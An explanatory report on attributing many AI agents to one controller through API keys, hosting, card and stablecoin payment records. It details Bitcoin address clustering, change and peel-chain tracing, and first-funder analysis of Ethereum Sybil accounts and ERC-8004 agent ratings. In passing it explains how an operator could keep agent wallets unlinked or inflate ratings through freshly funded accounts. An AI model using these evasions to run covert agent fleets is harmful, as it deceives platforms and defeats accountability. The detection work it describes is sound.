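# Tracing Many AI Agents to One Controller Through Payments, API Keys and Compute

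## What is being traced, and who holds the records

Tracing AI agents to a common controller means using records of what the agents consume to work out whether seemingly independent accounts belong to one person or organisation. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or paying for services, with little or no human approval of each step. The controller is the person or organisation that directs a set of agents and can stop them. When one party runs many identities that pose as independent, computer scientists call them Sybil identities. The practice is older than AI agents. People have long worked in teams to post fake product reviews, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same parallel.

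AI agents make it much easier for one person to run many accounts. In January 2026 the security company Wiz got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 1.5 million registered agents with about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a simple loop was enough to register millions more.

### A fleet of 200 agents

Suppose one operator runs 200 agents. Eighty post on social networks, seventy trade cryptocurrency, and fifty browse shops and fill in forms. Each has its own name, email address and writing style, and none mentions another. All 200 still need compute, API keys and a way to pay for them.

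Agents need a model to decide each next step. If the operator buys access from a model provider (a company that runs a model and sells its use), every request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Websites also issue API keys to the agents that post on them. Both kinds of key work like passwords and don't identify the person using them. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, whoever holds a valid key can act as the agent.

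The surrounding software has to run on a computer, probably one rented in a data centre, and its traffic has to come from an IP address, the number that tells other machines where to send a reply. The operator may pay for all of this by card, or the agents may make the payments themselves in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer tries to hold its price at one unit of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. The x402 protocol lets software pay for web requests this way.

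### How a public ledger records a payment

Stablecoins move on blockchains, which are lists of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New entries go into blocks, and each block contains a hash (a short mathematical fingerprint) of the block before it, so nobody can change an old entry without redoing every block after it. *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the best-known blockchain, proposed a way for people to pay each other online without a financial institution. The record of payments is therefore public rather than held by a bank.

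An address is an identifier on a blockchain that can receive and send funds. Whoever has the matching private key, a secret number, can spend those funds. One owner can create any number of addresses without giving a name. Nakamoto's section on privacy compares this to the tape of a stock exchange, which makes the time and size of each trade public but not who made it, and recommends a new key pair for every transaction.

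How much the ledger reveals about ownership depends on how it records funds. Bitcoin's ledger holds separate coins of any size, each locked to an address, and a payment uses up whole coins and creates new ones. Suppose a trading agent has 0.4 bitcoin in a coin at one address and 0.3 in a coin at another, and owes someone 0.6. Its software spends both coins, sends 0.6 to the payee and returns the remaining 0.1, less a fee, to an address of its own. Anyone can see the two old addresses in one transaction and guess that they have the same owner. Nakamoto conceded that such linking was unavoidable.

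Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account, as a bank does. An ordinary transfer draws on a single account, so the clue used for Bitcoin is not available. The first payment into an account offers another clue. A new account starts empty and ordinarily needs a little ether, the network's own currency, to pay transaction fees. The ledger shows which address sent it. Base, the Ethereum-based chain of the exchange Coinbase, also uses account balances.

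### Who holds which record

| What the fleet uses | Record it leaves | Who holds it | What the holder usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls bought from a provider | API key, billing account, time and size of requests, often their text | Model provider | Calls to rival providers; the end user, if a reseller sits in between |
| A downloaded model | The operator's own logs, if any | The operator | (no outside party has the requests) |
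| Rented computing power | Customer account, payment method, hours of use, IP addresses assigned | Cloud host | What the machines are doing |
| Network addresses | Which subscriber had which IP address, and when | Internet provider, cloud host or proxy seller | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Card payments | Cardholder, merchant, amount, time | Card processor and issuing bank | What the agents did with the service |
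| Stablecoin payments | Sending and receiving address, amount, time | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | Names |
| Stablecoins bought with ordinary money | Customer's verified identity, address of withdrawal | Exchange or other custodial platform | The purpose of later payments |
| Posts, trades and page visits | Site account, IP address, time, content | Affected website | The model, the host's customer and the payer |

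When one of the fifty browsing agents leaves a glowing review at a shop, the shop has the text, a site account and an IP address. The address belongs to a cloud host, which has a customer account and perhaps a card number, but no reason to know about the review. The model provider may have the request that produced the text, filed under an API key that the shop has never seen. The card issuer has two charges from two technology companies, which look like the charges any small software firm might have. Someone with all four sets of records might connect them in minutes, but by default nobody has all four.

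*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what different companies can see of an agent's activity. A deployer, the paper's term for the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, can in principle see everything that goes into and out of that system. A company whose tool or website the agent uses sees only the requests that reach it. The deployer's view can also be incomplete, because a user can combine systems from several deployers, or download a model and run it without one. Some deployers also promise not to keep logs; in early 2024, Google's version of that promise was to delete them after 72 hours.

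Identifiers do not carry over from one record holder to the next. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an API key belongs to one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity at a shop to its activity at an exchange. IP addresses change hands and serve several users at once. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes extra records solely to join the isolated logs of separate layers into one trail. This helps with operators who want an audit trail, but the operator of a covert fleet presumably does not want one.

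Finance shows that records can be joined across companies where the law requires it. The US commodities regulator, the CFTC, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues cite this as a case where a regulator needs identifiable data.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People may conclude from a shared card or IP address that two agents use the same resource, have the same owner, are coordinated by that owner, or belong to a particular named person. Evidence for one of these conclusions often doesn't support the next.

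A record can show that two agents share a resource. For example, a forum's log can show that two of the posting agents connected from the same IP address. But this is weak evidence that they share a controller, because some internet providers put many customers behind one address. Money from the same large exchange is also weak evidence that two trading agents share a controller, because such an exchange serves many unrelated customers.

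To show a shared owner, an investigator has to show that only one party could have used the resource. A private key that signs for both addresses is good evidence, as is a single billing account behind both API keys. The investigator then has to rule out theft, lending and resale. For example, Wiz found working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text, in private messages between Moltbook agents. Anyone who read those messages could have made model calls on a stranger's account, and the provider's records would have pointed to the stranger.

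Coordination depends on who gives the instructions. An agency might run agents for forty clients from one cloud account, paying every bill while each client decides what its own agents do. Payment records would make the agency look like the controller of all of them. A common source of prompts, or a single command that stops every agent at once, would be better evidence, but consumption records seldom contain either. Acting in step does not by itself prove common control, since Reid and colleagues describe how agents of different organisations can drift into collusion without a common owner.

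To name the person behind a trace, investigators need a record that links the trace to an identity. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, uses fingerprints and typing rhythms as examples. Without a database linking them to identities, an investigator can say that the same individual was behind two intrusions but not who it was. For an IP address, the database is the internet provider's list of subscribers, which US investigators can subpoena, if the provider still has the logs. For a stablecoin address, it is often the customer file an exchange compiles through "know your customer" (KYC) checks. Lin also distinguishes between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and warns that finding one does not necessarily reveal the next.

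The four claims need not be established in order. Police may get an account holder's name in an afternoon but never establish that this person directed anything. The reverse happened in 2013, when the security company Mandiant attributed years of coordinated intrusions to a unit of the Chinese army and profiled several of the hackers. According to Lin, Mandiant could not determine their real names with any certainty.

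Moltbook's database tied agents to owner accounts, which is decent evidence of shared ownership but does not show whether an owner's 88 agents worked together. The owner records held email addresses and social media handles, which anyone can make up, so fewer than 17,000 people may have owned the agents.

### Tying an agent to its owner, and telling agents apart

People want to trace AI agents to a controller mostly so that they can hold someone responsible, since agents are not legal entities and a court cannot fine one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that attributing an agent's actions to a person or company would discourage misuse, give counterparties recourse when things go wrong, and let existing law apply, for instance by showing on whose behalf an agent entered a contract. The paper proposes "identity binding", which means authenticating an identity and then linking it to the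 agent or its actions, as number plates do for cars. The identity need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it until someone has a legal reason to ask for it.

Where controllers accept such a scheme, most of the investigative work in tracing becomes unnecessary. Many will not accept it, and their agents will still have to be traced by inference from records. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no such issuer, and nobody can compel them to carry an identity. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, adds that even blameless users have a reason to stay hidden, since any link back to them could lead to a lawsuit.

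Arbel and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an AI's actions to a human principal, much as KYC rules tie a bank transfer to a customer. "Thick" identity tells AI agents apart from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. They think law will need both, because an owner may be abroad, have no money or be genuinely unable to foresee what the agent would do. In those cases, they want sanctions to fall on the agent itself.

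Tracing through payments and compute is a search for thin identity. If all 200 names in the fleet lead to one operator, the shop with the fake review has little reason to care whether they are 200 agents or one program with 200 logins. Establishing thick identity would require evidence about goals and memory, which billing records do not contain.

### How to score a linking method

Nearly every method of linking accounts is a heuristic, a rule that is usually right but can fail. Two measures of its accuracy are precision, the share of asserted links that are true, and recall, the share of true links that the method finds.

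Suppose a website has 1,000 accounts. The fleet owns 200 of them, and 800 unrelated people own one each. A method picks out 160 accounts as the fleet's and is right about 120 of them. Its precision is 120 out of 160, or 75%. Its recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The other 40 accounts it picked out are false merges, meaning they belong to strangers but were grouped with the operator's accounts.

The same result looks worse if one counts pairs of accounts, as some studies do. Putting 160 accounts in one cluster implies 12,720 pairs with a common owner, of which 7,140 are real, so precision drops to 56%. The fleet contains 19,900 true pairs, so recall drops to 36%. Published accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each study counted.

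Precision also depends on the number of strangers. The method in the example wrongly flagged 40 of 800 strangers, or 5%. On a site with 100,000 strangers, the same error rate would produce 5,000 false merges alongside the 120 correct ones. Precision would fall to about 2%, while recall would stay at 60%. A rule that did well on a small test set can therefore be useless as grounds for banning anyone on a large platform, though it may still be a sensible way to choose which accounts to look at more closely.

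## Linking Bitcoin addresses to one owner

The oldest way to group blockchain addresses by owner is to assign all the addresses that fund one transaction to the same owner. Nakamoto conceded that such transactions unavoidably link their addresses. Researchers call this method the multi-input, or sometimes co-spend, heuristic. Each coin needs a signature from its own address's private key, and usually one party holds all the keys that sign a payment. The heuristic fails in some cases, such as a CoinJoin, where strangers build one transaction together and each signs for their own coins.

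A joint signature points to whoever operates the keys, who may not own the money. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole et al., 2013) treats a wallet service as the controller of every address it creates, although the funds belong to many unrelated customers.

### Merging addresses step by step

These links are transitive. If addresses A and B sign one transaction, and B and C sign another, the analyst concludes that A and C have the same owner, even though they never signed together. An algorithm called union-find can group addresses this way across millions of transactions.

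Every address starts as a cluster of one, with a pointer to itself. To find an address's cluster, the program follows pointers from that address until it reaches one that points to itself, which is the cluster's representative. To merge the clusters of two addresses, the program finds both representatives and, if they differ, points one at the other. It does this for the input addresses of every transaction on the ledger.

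Here is the procedure on seven addresses, A to G, and six transactions:

| Transaction | Addresses that sign | What the program does | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Points B at A | {A, B}, C, D, E, F, G |
| 2 | C, D | Points D at C | {A, B}, {C, D}, E, F, G |
| 3 | E | Nothing, since E signs alone | {A, B}, {C, D}, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, C | Finds representatives A and C, points C at A | {A, B, C, D}, E, F, G |
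| 5 | F, G | Points G at F | {A, B, C, D}, E, {F, G} |
| 6 | A, D | Finds representative A for both, changes nothing | {A, B, C, D}, E, {F, G} |

B and C jointly sign transaction 4, which puts A, B, C and D in one cluster. This links A and D before they first sign together, in transaction 6. E always signs alone, so this rule never links it to another address.

The example depends on B and C each signing twice. If every address received one coin and signed only once, as Nakamoto recommended, no cluster could grow larger than the inputs of a single transaction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), Harrigan and Fretter concluded that the rule works so well mainly because people reuse addresses and combine coins when they could avoid it.

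### From clusters to names

Reid and Harrigan (2011), in *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, applied the rule to the whole ledger as of July 2011, which held about 1.25 million addresses. They found 86,641 clusters of two or more addresses, while 795,037 addresses, or 63% of the total, were not linked to any other. To attach names, they searched forums and Twitter for Bitcoin addresses people had posted, and collected the IP addresses that one site published when it gave away small amounts of bitcoin. A name for one address then applied to its whole cluster.

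Meiklejohn's group opened accounts at exchanges, joined mining pools, gambled and bought coffee, and noted which addresses each business used. Their 344 transactions let them label 1,070 addresses by hand with the owner's name. They then extended those labels to more than 1.8 million addresses by clustering, using a second rule to identify change addresses.

The multi-input rule also failed to link some addresses whose owner was not trying to hide the connection. Meiklejohn and colleagues found 20 clusters that all belonged to Mt. Gox, then a large exchange. They attributed this to big services keeping funds in separate accounts so that a thief who gets into one cannot take everything.

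Jonas Nick made an early measurement for ordinary users in 2015 by exploiting a flaw in a lightweight wallet program to learn which addresses belonged to each of 37,585 wallets. *How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) reports that the multi-input heuristic alone could link more than 69% of the addresses on average. This recall is decent, but it applies only to people who used that program.

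### Change addresses and peel chains

Suppose that in transaction 1 of the example, A and B paid a shop, and the wallet sent what was left over to E, a new address of the same owner. An analyst who recognised E as the change address could add it to the cluster with A and B. But the ledger does not mark which output is the payment and which is the change, so analysts have to guess from the habits of people and wallet software:

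- Wallet programs often create a new address for change, whereas a shop may have given its address to earlier customers.
- People tend to pay round sums, so the untidy amount is more likely to be the change.
- If a wallet spends coins of 0.4 and 0.3 bitcoin and the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1, the 0.1 is probably change. Either coin alone would have covered a payment of 0.1.
- Bitcoin has several address formats, and change normally goes to the format that the payer already uses.
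- The transaction that later spends the change should resemble the payer's other transactions, for example in its version number and fee settings.

Change often goes straight into the next payment. Someone with a coin of 100 bitcoin might pay out 2, use the 98 in change to pay out 3, then spend from the remaining 95, and may continue like this for hundreds of payments. Meiklejohn and colleagues called this a peel chain, because each payment peels a little off the original sum. An analyst who can identify the change at every step can follow the owner along the whole chain and collect the owner's addresses.

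Kappos and colleagues automated this with a program that first records which transaction settings and address formats a known cluster uses, and whether its change tends to be the first or the last output. At each step of a chain, the program looks for outputs that are in the usual position, use a recorded address format, and were later spent in a transaction with recorded settings. If exactly one output qualifies, the program follows it. Otherwise, it stops.

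Kappos and colleagues tried the method on Bitcoin addresses that ransomware victims had posted on a help forum. The multi-input heuristic produced 169 clusters from 52 families of ransomware, with no overlap between families. After the program followed the peel chains, the clusters of two families, Dharma and Phobos, merged. The Dharma chains also paid one address in the expanded Phobos cluster 83 times. They think this fits an existing suspicion that one group runs both, but say that it needs more investigation. Two separate gangs doing business together could also make frequent payments.

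### Three tests of accuracy

To test a linking rule, researchers need to know who owns the addresses, but on a blockchain they usually don't. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) argues that without ownership data, nobody can measure each rule's error rate precisely, which makes the results harder to defend in court. Researchers have developed several substitutes for this data.

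Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, used later transactions to identify the change in earlier payments. If a later transaction had spent from both E and A, the multi-input heuristic would have put E in A's cluster, revealing that E was the change in transaction 1. They searched the ledger up to June 2021 and found 53 million two-output payments whose change had been revealed this way. Removing doubtful cases and 15 million payments where the change address was already known at the time left 35.26 million payments with known change.

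Most of the 26 change-rule variants they tested made few errors but individually found only 10% to 30% of the change outputs. They then combined the rules in a random forest, a model that pools the results of many decision trees, and tested it on a fifth of the data, which they had kept out of training. The random forest found 82% of the change outputs while mistaking only 0.06% of payments for change. A simple vote among the rules found 39% at the same error rate.

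This test over-represents careless users, because an owner who never reuses an address is unlikely to be in it. Of the test payments, 38.9% had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the payments whose change output was still unknown. An operator who carefully keeps agents separate would resemble the owners missing from the test. Möser and Narayanan also used the multi-input heuristic to determine the correct answers, so their test can't measure how often that heuristic is wrong.

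Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain tracing, supplied Kappos and colleagues with clusters that its staff had checked by hand, typically by asking the service that owned them. The researchers kept 60 genuine clusters, each active at some point between 2017 and 2021 and containing at most 3,415 addresses. They followed peel chains outwards from each cluster and checked whether Chainalysis had tagged the newly added transactions as belonging to another entity.

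By this measure, only 0.02% of the additions were wrong (the false discovery rate, or 100% minus precision), compared with 12.7% for the next-best change heuristic and 52% for the one that Meiklejohn's group published in 2013. The new method also increased the number of transactions in the average cluster by 124%, compared with 29% for the next-best. However, the researchers counted a transaction as correct whenever Chainalysis had no tag for it, so the true error rate could be well above 0.02%. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than that figure, since the same lenient rule applied to all of them.

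In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested the multi-input heuristic against lists of addresses that European crypto companies had to report by law. When they scored only the listed addresses, the heuristic never merged two companies, and it found 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company. When they scored whole clusters, including addresses that were not on any list, precision was 36% and recall was 44%. For some companies, the heuristic failed almost completely.

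One method can produce both sets of scores. Suppose a company reports 100 addresses, and the heuristic puts 70 of them in a cluster with 130 addresses that nobody reported. If only reported addresses count, the cluster has no mistakes, because it contains no other company's reported addresses. If all 200 addresses count, only 35% are known to be the company's. The true share is higher if the company's report left out some of the 130. But an investigator who wants to freeze funds starts with the full cluster and has to decide what to do about all 200 addresses.

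Counting pairs also gives large owners most of the weight. A company with 10,000 addresses has about 50 million pairs, while twenty companies with 100 addresses each have 99,000 pairs in total. A method could find every pair at the large company, miss every pair at the other twenty, and report a recall of 99.8%. Müller and colleagues attribute their 71% to one large service. Such an average shows little about how well a method would work on an operator with a few hundred addresses.

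The two earlier studies tested whether a program can recognise change, starting from clusters that the researchers already trusted. Müller and colleagues examined whether investigators should trust the clusters at all, so the very low error rates in the earlier studies don't contradict Müller's result.

Commercial tracing products have a similar gap between precision and recall. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with ground-truth data on three illegal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but coverage ranged from 25% to 95% depending on the service. A Chainalysis label linking an address to such a service is therefore probably right, but the lack of one doesn't rule out a link.

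### How one bad link ruins a cluster

When an analyst wrongly merges two clusters, the number of false pairs created is the product of the cluster sizes. Suppose one operator owns 500 addresses, another owns 2,000, and the analyst has identified both clusters perfectly. The clusters contain 124,750 and 1,999,000 pairs of addresses that share an owner. The analyst then mistakes a payment between the two operators for change. Union-find merges the clusters, which adds 1,000,000 false pairs and lowers pairwise precision from 100% to 68%. If the same mistake had added a single stray address, it would have created at most 2,000 false pairs.

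Repeatedly mislabelling outputs as change can merge the clusters of different owners, which researchers call cluster collapse. In 2013, Meiklejohn and colleagues treated an output as change if its address was the only new one in the transaction, and counted an error whenever such an address later received money again. They first estimated an error rate of 13%. It fell to 1% when they made an exception for a gambling site that returned winnings to the address that had placed the bet, and to 0.17% when they waited a week before labelling an output as change. Even so, one cluster of 1.6 million addresses included the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road. They had to identify and exclude the transaction patterns responsible, then remove a few more errors by hand.

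Möser and Narayanan had the same problem with a much better model. They applied it to about 310 million payments whose change output was unknown, and accepted only predictions with a probability of at least 99%. In the test data, this threshold had a false positive rate of 0.044%. At that rate, 310 million payments would produce more than 100,000 wrong links. Linking addresses this way produced a cluster of 224 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 clusters they could identify by name.

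Möser and Narayanan addressed this by using the payments as well as the change. When the model is almost certain that an output is a payment from one cluster to another, the program records that the two clusters must stay apart and skips any merge that would join them. This blocked 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which two named clusters had joined. It presumably blocked some correct merges too, as they accept. The method still needs a strict threshold, since the number of collapsed clusters rose to 60 when they allowed a false positive rate of 1%.

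People who match ordinary database records have the same problem. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes single weak links that joined hundreds of unrelated records. The remedy was to compare representative pairs from both groups before every merge, instead of relying on the one link that prompted the merge. This gave the best balance of precision and recall on four of six test datasets.

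Analysts can also look for bad merges after clustering. Kappos and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise clusters corrupted by CoinJoins, based on how consistent each cluster's transaction patterns were. It missed 6 of 60 bad clusters, while an existing CoinJoin detector missed 12. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026) trained a neural network to place addresses near each other if their positions in the payment network suggest one owner. They then split clusters whose parts lay far apart.

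They tested this on pairs of addresses belonging to known organisations. The standard heuristics falsely merged 22.7% of all the pairs, and splitting reduced that to 8.8%. Splitting also removed many true links, so recall fell from 73% to 56% while precision rose from 65% to 79%, as calculated from their figures. In the same test, their reimplementation of Möser and Narayanan's method barely helped, with 22.4% of pairs still falsely merged. The test used transactions that involved at least two known addresses, where the payer and payee are easy to confuse, so these error rates may be higher than for random pairs.

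Avoiding false links is worth losing some true ones. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters can lead to false convictions as well as failures to convict the guilty.

### Why a fleet of agents may never sign together

Suppose each of the fleet's seventy trading agents has its own Bitcoin wallet. The multi-input and change heuristics can still group each agent's addresses into a cluster. But each agent pays with its own keys, so no ordinary payment carries the signatures of two agents, and the analyst gets seventy clusters that look like seventy customers. Mt. Gox's addresses fell into 20 clusters even though it wasn't trying to hide, and an operator who deliberately keeps agents apart can make their addresses harder to link.

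The operator might reveal that the wallets share an owner when collecting the profits. A single transaction that empties all seventy wallets needs signatures from all of them, so the multi-input heuristic would merge their seventy clusters into one. Emptying the wallets one by one avoids this but costs somewhat more in fees. An analyst might well notice seventy transfers to the same address, but the heuristic wouldn't link the wallets on that basis, because receiving money requires no signature.

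Shared software is another possible clue. If all seventy agents run the same code, their transactions will probably have the same settings and put the change in the same place, but so will many strangers' transactions. In Kappos and colleagues' data, 26 of the 120 clusters had identical settings and address formats, the defaults of the standard Bitcoin wallet. Habits like these help to choose between the two or three outputs of one transaction, which is much easier than finding seventy wallets in the whole ledger. Kappos and colleagues also note that randomising the settings requires some technical skill but no money or computing power. A programmer who writes the payment code for a fleet presumably has that skill.

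Agents that keep their money with a custodial platform (a company that holds funds for many customers) cause the opposite problem. Of the 197 ransomware addresses that had received payments, 20 were in clusters averaging 2.9 million addresses, because the criminals had used exchanges and similar services. An analyst who clustered a fleet's addresses at such a platform would find them in the same cluster as every other customer's addresses.

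The multi-input heuristic does not work on account-balance chains such as Ethereum and Base, so analysts need other kinds of link there, each with its own assumptions. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) groups traders on the Solana blockchain by their funding, but treats each group only as a candidate because a common service can connect unrelated people. Union-find merges addresses through these links just as it does through joint signatures, so a wrong link can do just as much damage.

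## Shared funding on Ethereum-type chains and in agent registries

An ordinary payment on Ethereum or Base draws on one account, so it lacks the joint signatures that link Bitcoin addresses. Analysts instead look at where accounts got their first money, where they eventually send their money, and whether they transact at the same times and in the same amounts.

### Cashing out through one exchange account

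An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address, which the exchange controls. It later moves the money to a main address, called a hot wallet, which holds many customers' funds. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) traces a deposit of about 174.66 ether at the exchange Binance, which soon moved it to a hot wallet. If two accounts pay into the same deposit address, the money is probably credited to the same customer, who probably owns both accounts.

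The ledger doesn't mark deposit addresses, so analysts have to find them. *Tutela* (2022), an open-source tool that shows Ethereum users how exposed they are, starts from a list of exchanges' main addresses. It searches for addresses that received a payment from an ordinary account and then forwarded a similar amount to an exchange. Two settings limit the difference between the amounts and the time between the transfers. If these limits are loose, the search will also pick up people who were paid and then deposited the money themselves.

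*Tutela* attributes all the uncertainty to whether an address is a deposit address. This seems too generous to the rule, because anyone can pay into a deposit address. A freelancer might give one to five clients, and the rule would then assign all five clients' addresses to one owner. Deposit-address reuse was the most productive of three rules that together clustered 17.9% of the ordinary accounts active in Ethereum's first four years, but that figure doesn't show how many of the links were right.

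With this rule, an analyst can link agents that the multi-input heuristic misses, such as seventy trading agents that send their profits to the same deposit address in separate transactions. To avoid this, the operator would usually need several exchange accounts, which are harder to get than blockchain addresses if the exchange verifies identities.

### First funders and token giveaways

Token giveaways, or airdrops, prompted much of the work on linking Ethereum accounts. A project gives tokens to accounts that have used its service, so a person with a hundred accounts may collect a hundred shares. *ZAPs* (Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and colleagues, 2026) reports that airdrops now routinely distribute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some operators split their money across hundreds of accounts to qualify.

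Projects that want to exclude such operators look for signs that accounts were set up in bulk. Someone setting up a hundred accounts may send each one the same sum within a few minutes, run the same steps on all of them, and then gather the tokens at one address. Each sign has innocent explanations, since many people deposit round sums or follow the same online guide to an airdrop, so analysts tend to combine several signs.

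Tracing usually starts with the first funder, the address that sent a new account its first money. *ZAPs* describes a way to find Sybil identities from first funders. Most of its authors work for Zeru Finance, which developed the system, so they have a commercial interest in how well it performs.

Let φ(w) be the first funder of account w. The accounts with first funder a form a family, F(a) = {w : φ(w) = a}. The program ignores families with only one member. It also ignores families with more than D members, on the assumption that their funders are exchanges or bridges (services that move funds between blockchains) with many unrelated customers.

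For each remaining family, the program measures how similarly the accounts behave, using attributes such as the timing of transactions, their value and the mix of services used. It divides the standard deviation of each attribute by its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, and averages the results over all K attributes:

CV(F) = (1/K) × Σ (standard deviation of attribute k in F ÷ mean of attribute k in F)

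Dividing by the mean makes it possible to average counts and dollar amounts together. A low CV means the accounts behave almost identically. The program labels a family as Sybil if its CV is below a threshold and its funder passes a check based on four structural measures.

Here is the procedure on 14 invented accounts, with D set at 5 and the CV threshold at 0.2, leaving out the check on the funder:

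| First funder | Accounts funded | Payments per day | Average payment, in dollars | CV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | not measured | not measured | none | Discarded as a likely exchange |
| P | 4 | 19, 20, 20, 21 | 4.80, 5.00, 5.00, 5.20 | 0.03 | Labelled as Sybil |
| Q | 3 | 2, 10, 30 | 5, 40, 150 | 0.90 | Not labelled |
| R | 1 | 12 | 9 | none | No family |

Across P's accounts, the coefficient of variation is 0.035 for payments per day and 0.028 for average payment, with a mean of about 0.03. Q might be someone who sent a little ether to three friends.

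If P had funded two more accounts, the family would have had six members, and the program would have treated P as an exchange and discarded the family. The size limit therefore excludes large fleets as well as exchange customers. An operator who funded 200 agents from one account would be missed with any limit below 200, however similar the agents were. A list of known exchange addresses would avoid this problem, but it has to be complete.

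Akshay SP and colleagues tried the method on 500 accounts. They removed 39 funders as exchanges or bridges, which left 32 families containing 97 accounts. Seventeen of the families were pairs, and the largest had eight members. Only nine families passed the check on the funder. One pair had received about $191 million and sent out about the same amount. The researchers thought it looked more like exchange infrastructure than an airdrop operation, so removing large funders had not eliminated all the false positives. They had no list of true owners to compare against, so they could not measure precision or recall.

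The scan also suggests that unrelated accounts often share a funder. A family of eight survived, so the size limit, D, must have been at least eight. If the researchers applied the limit as written, each of the 39 discarded funders had funded at least nine of the 500 accounts, and together they had funded at least 351. Most of the sample would then have shared a first funder with other accounts for reasons the researchers considered innocent.

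In a separate simulation, the full system cut a spam bot's rewards by 90% but a Sybil operator's by only 30%. Akshay SP and colleagues explain that each of the operator's accounts looks like a modest genuine user, so only the family analysis can catch it.

### Reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum-type chains, and its registries have been live since January 2026. The identity registry issues a token for each agent, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry. The reputation registry lets any account rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this ban by funding a new account with a small amount and using it to rate the agent.

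In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents. Most were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that declared a service.

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers with a common controller by recording which address first sent each reviewer the chain's own currency, then following these payments back to a common root. If A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's tree. The ZAPs method would miss this link because it compares only the immediate funders. Xiong and colleagues also merged trees across chains when the same address was the first funder on more than one chain.

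They flagged reviewers who shared a root, then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers' ratings:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
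| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.1% | 75.8% | 96.8% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

An earlier version of the study put the Ethereum share at 73.5%, a difference of one reviewer. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain is less solid than the others because it represents only 45 of 76 people or programs.

Some agents had enough ratings left after the flagged ones were removed to compare their scores with and without them. The flagged ratings had raised the median score among these agents by 7 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 10.3 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9 points on Base. If the flagged reviewers were all promoting their own agents, one would expect higher scores on all three chains. Some may have been attacking rivals, or running automated rating services that give everyone mediocre marks. A rating service that uses twenty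 accounts has a single controller, but it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

### How exchange customers could end up among the flagged

Xiong and colleagues excluded first funders that were smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, and kept those that were ordinary accounts, which are controlled by a private key. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, but Xiong and colleagues don't mention exchange wallets. Two strangers who each opened an account with ether from the same exchange could therefore end up in the same tree, along with any reviewers they later funded.

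The number of reviewers this affects is hard to determine, but the 500-account scan in *ZAPs* gives a rough idea. If at least 351 of those accounts had large shared funders and another 97 belonged to small families, a rule that kept every funder would flag 448 of the 500, or about 90%, which is close to the figure for Base. The comparison is loose because some of the 39 discarded funders may have been smart contracts, which Xiong and colleagues would also have excluded. Still, a rate of 90% is possible in a sample where most of the sharing is innocent. Checking the largest roots against public lists of exchange addresses would answer much of the question.

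The study gives no error rate and had no list of reviewers' true owners from which to calculate one. Its description of the method calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, but the abstract makes the stronger claim that the flagged reviewers exhibit coordinated Sybil behaviour.

The evidence is much stronger for some of the large groups, because Xiong and colleagues also examined how those groups wrote their ratings. They divided the number of agents a group had rated by the number of ratings it had written. A low result means the group kept rating the same agents. They also calculated the share of ratings in which a reviewer rated an agent it had rated before, and measured how often each group reused the same scores and tags.

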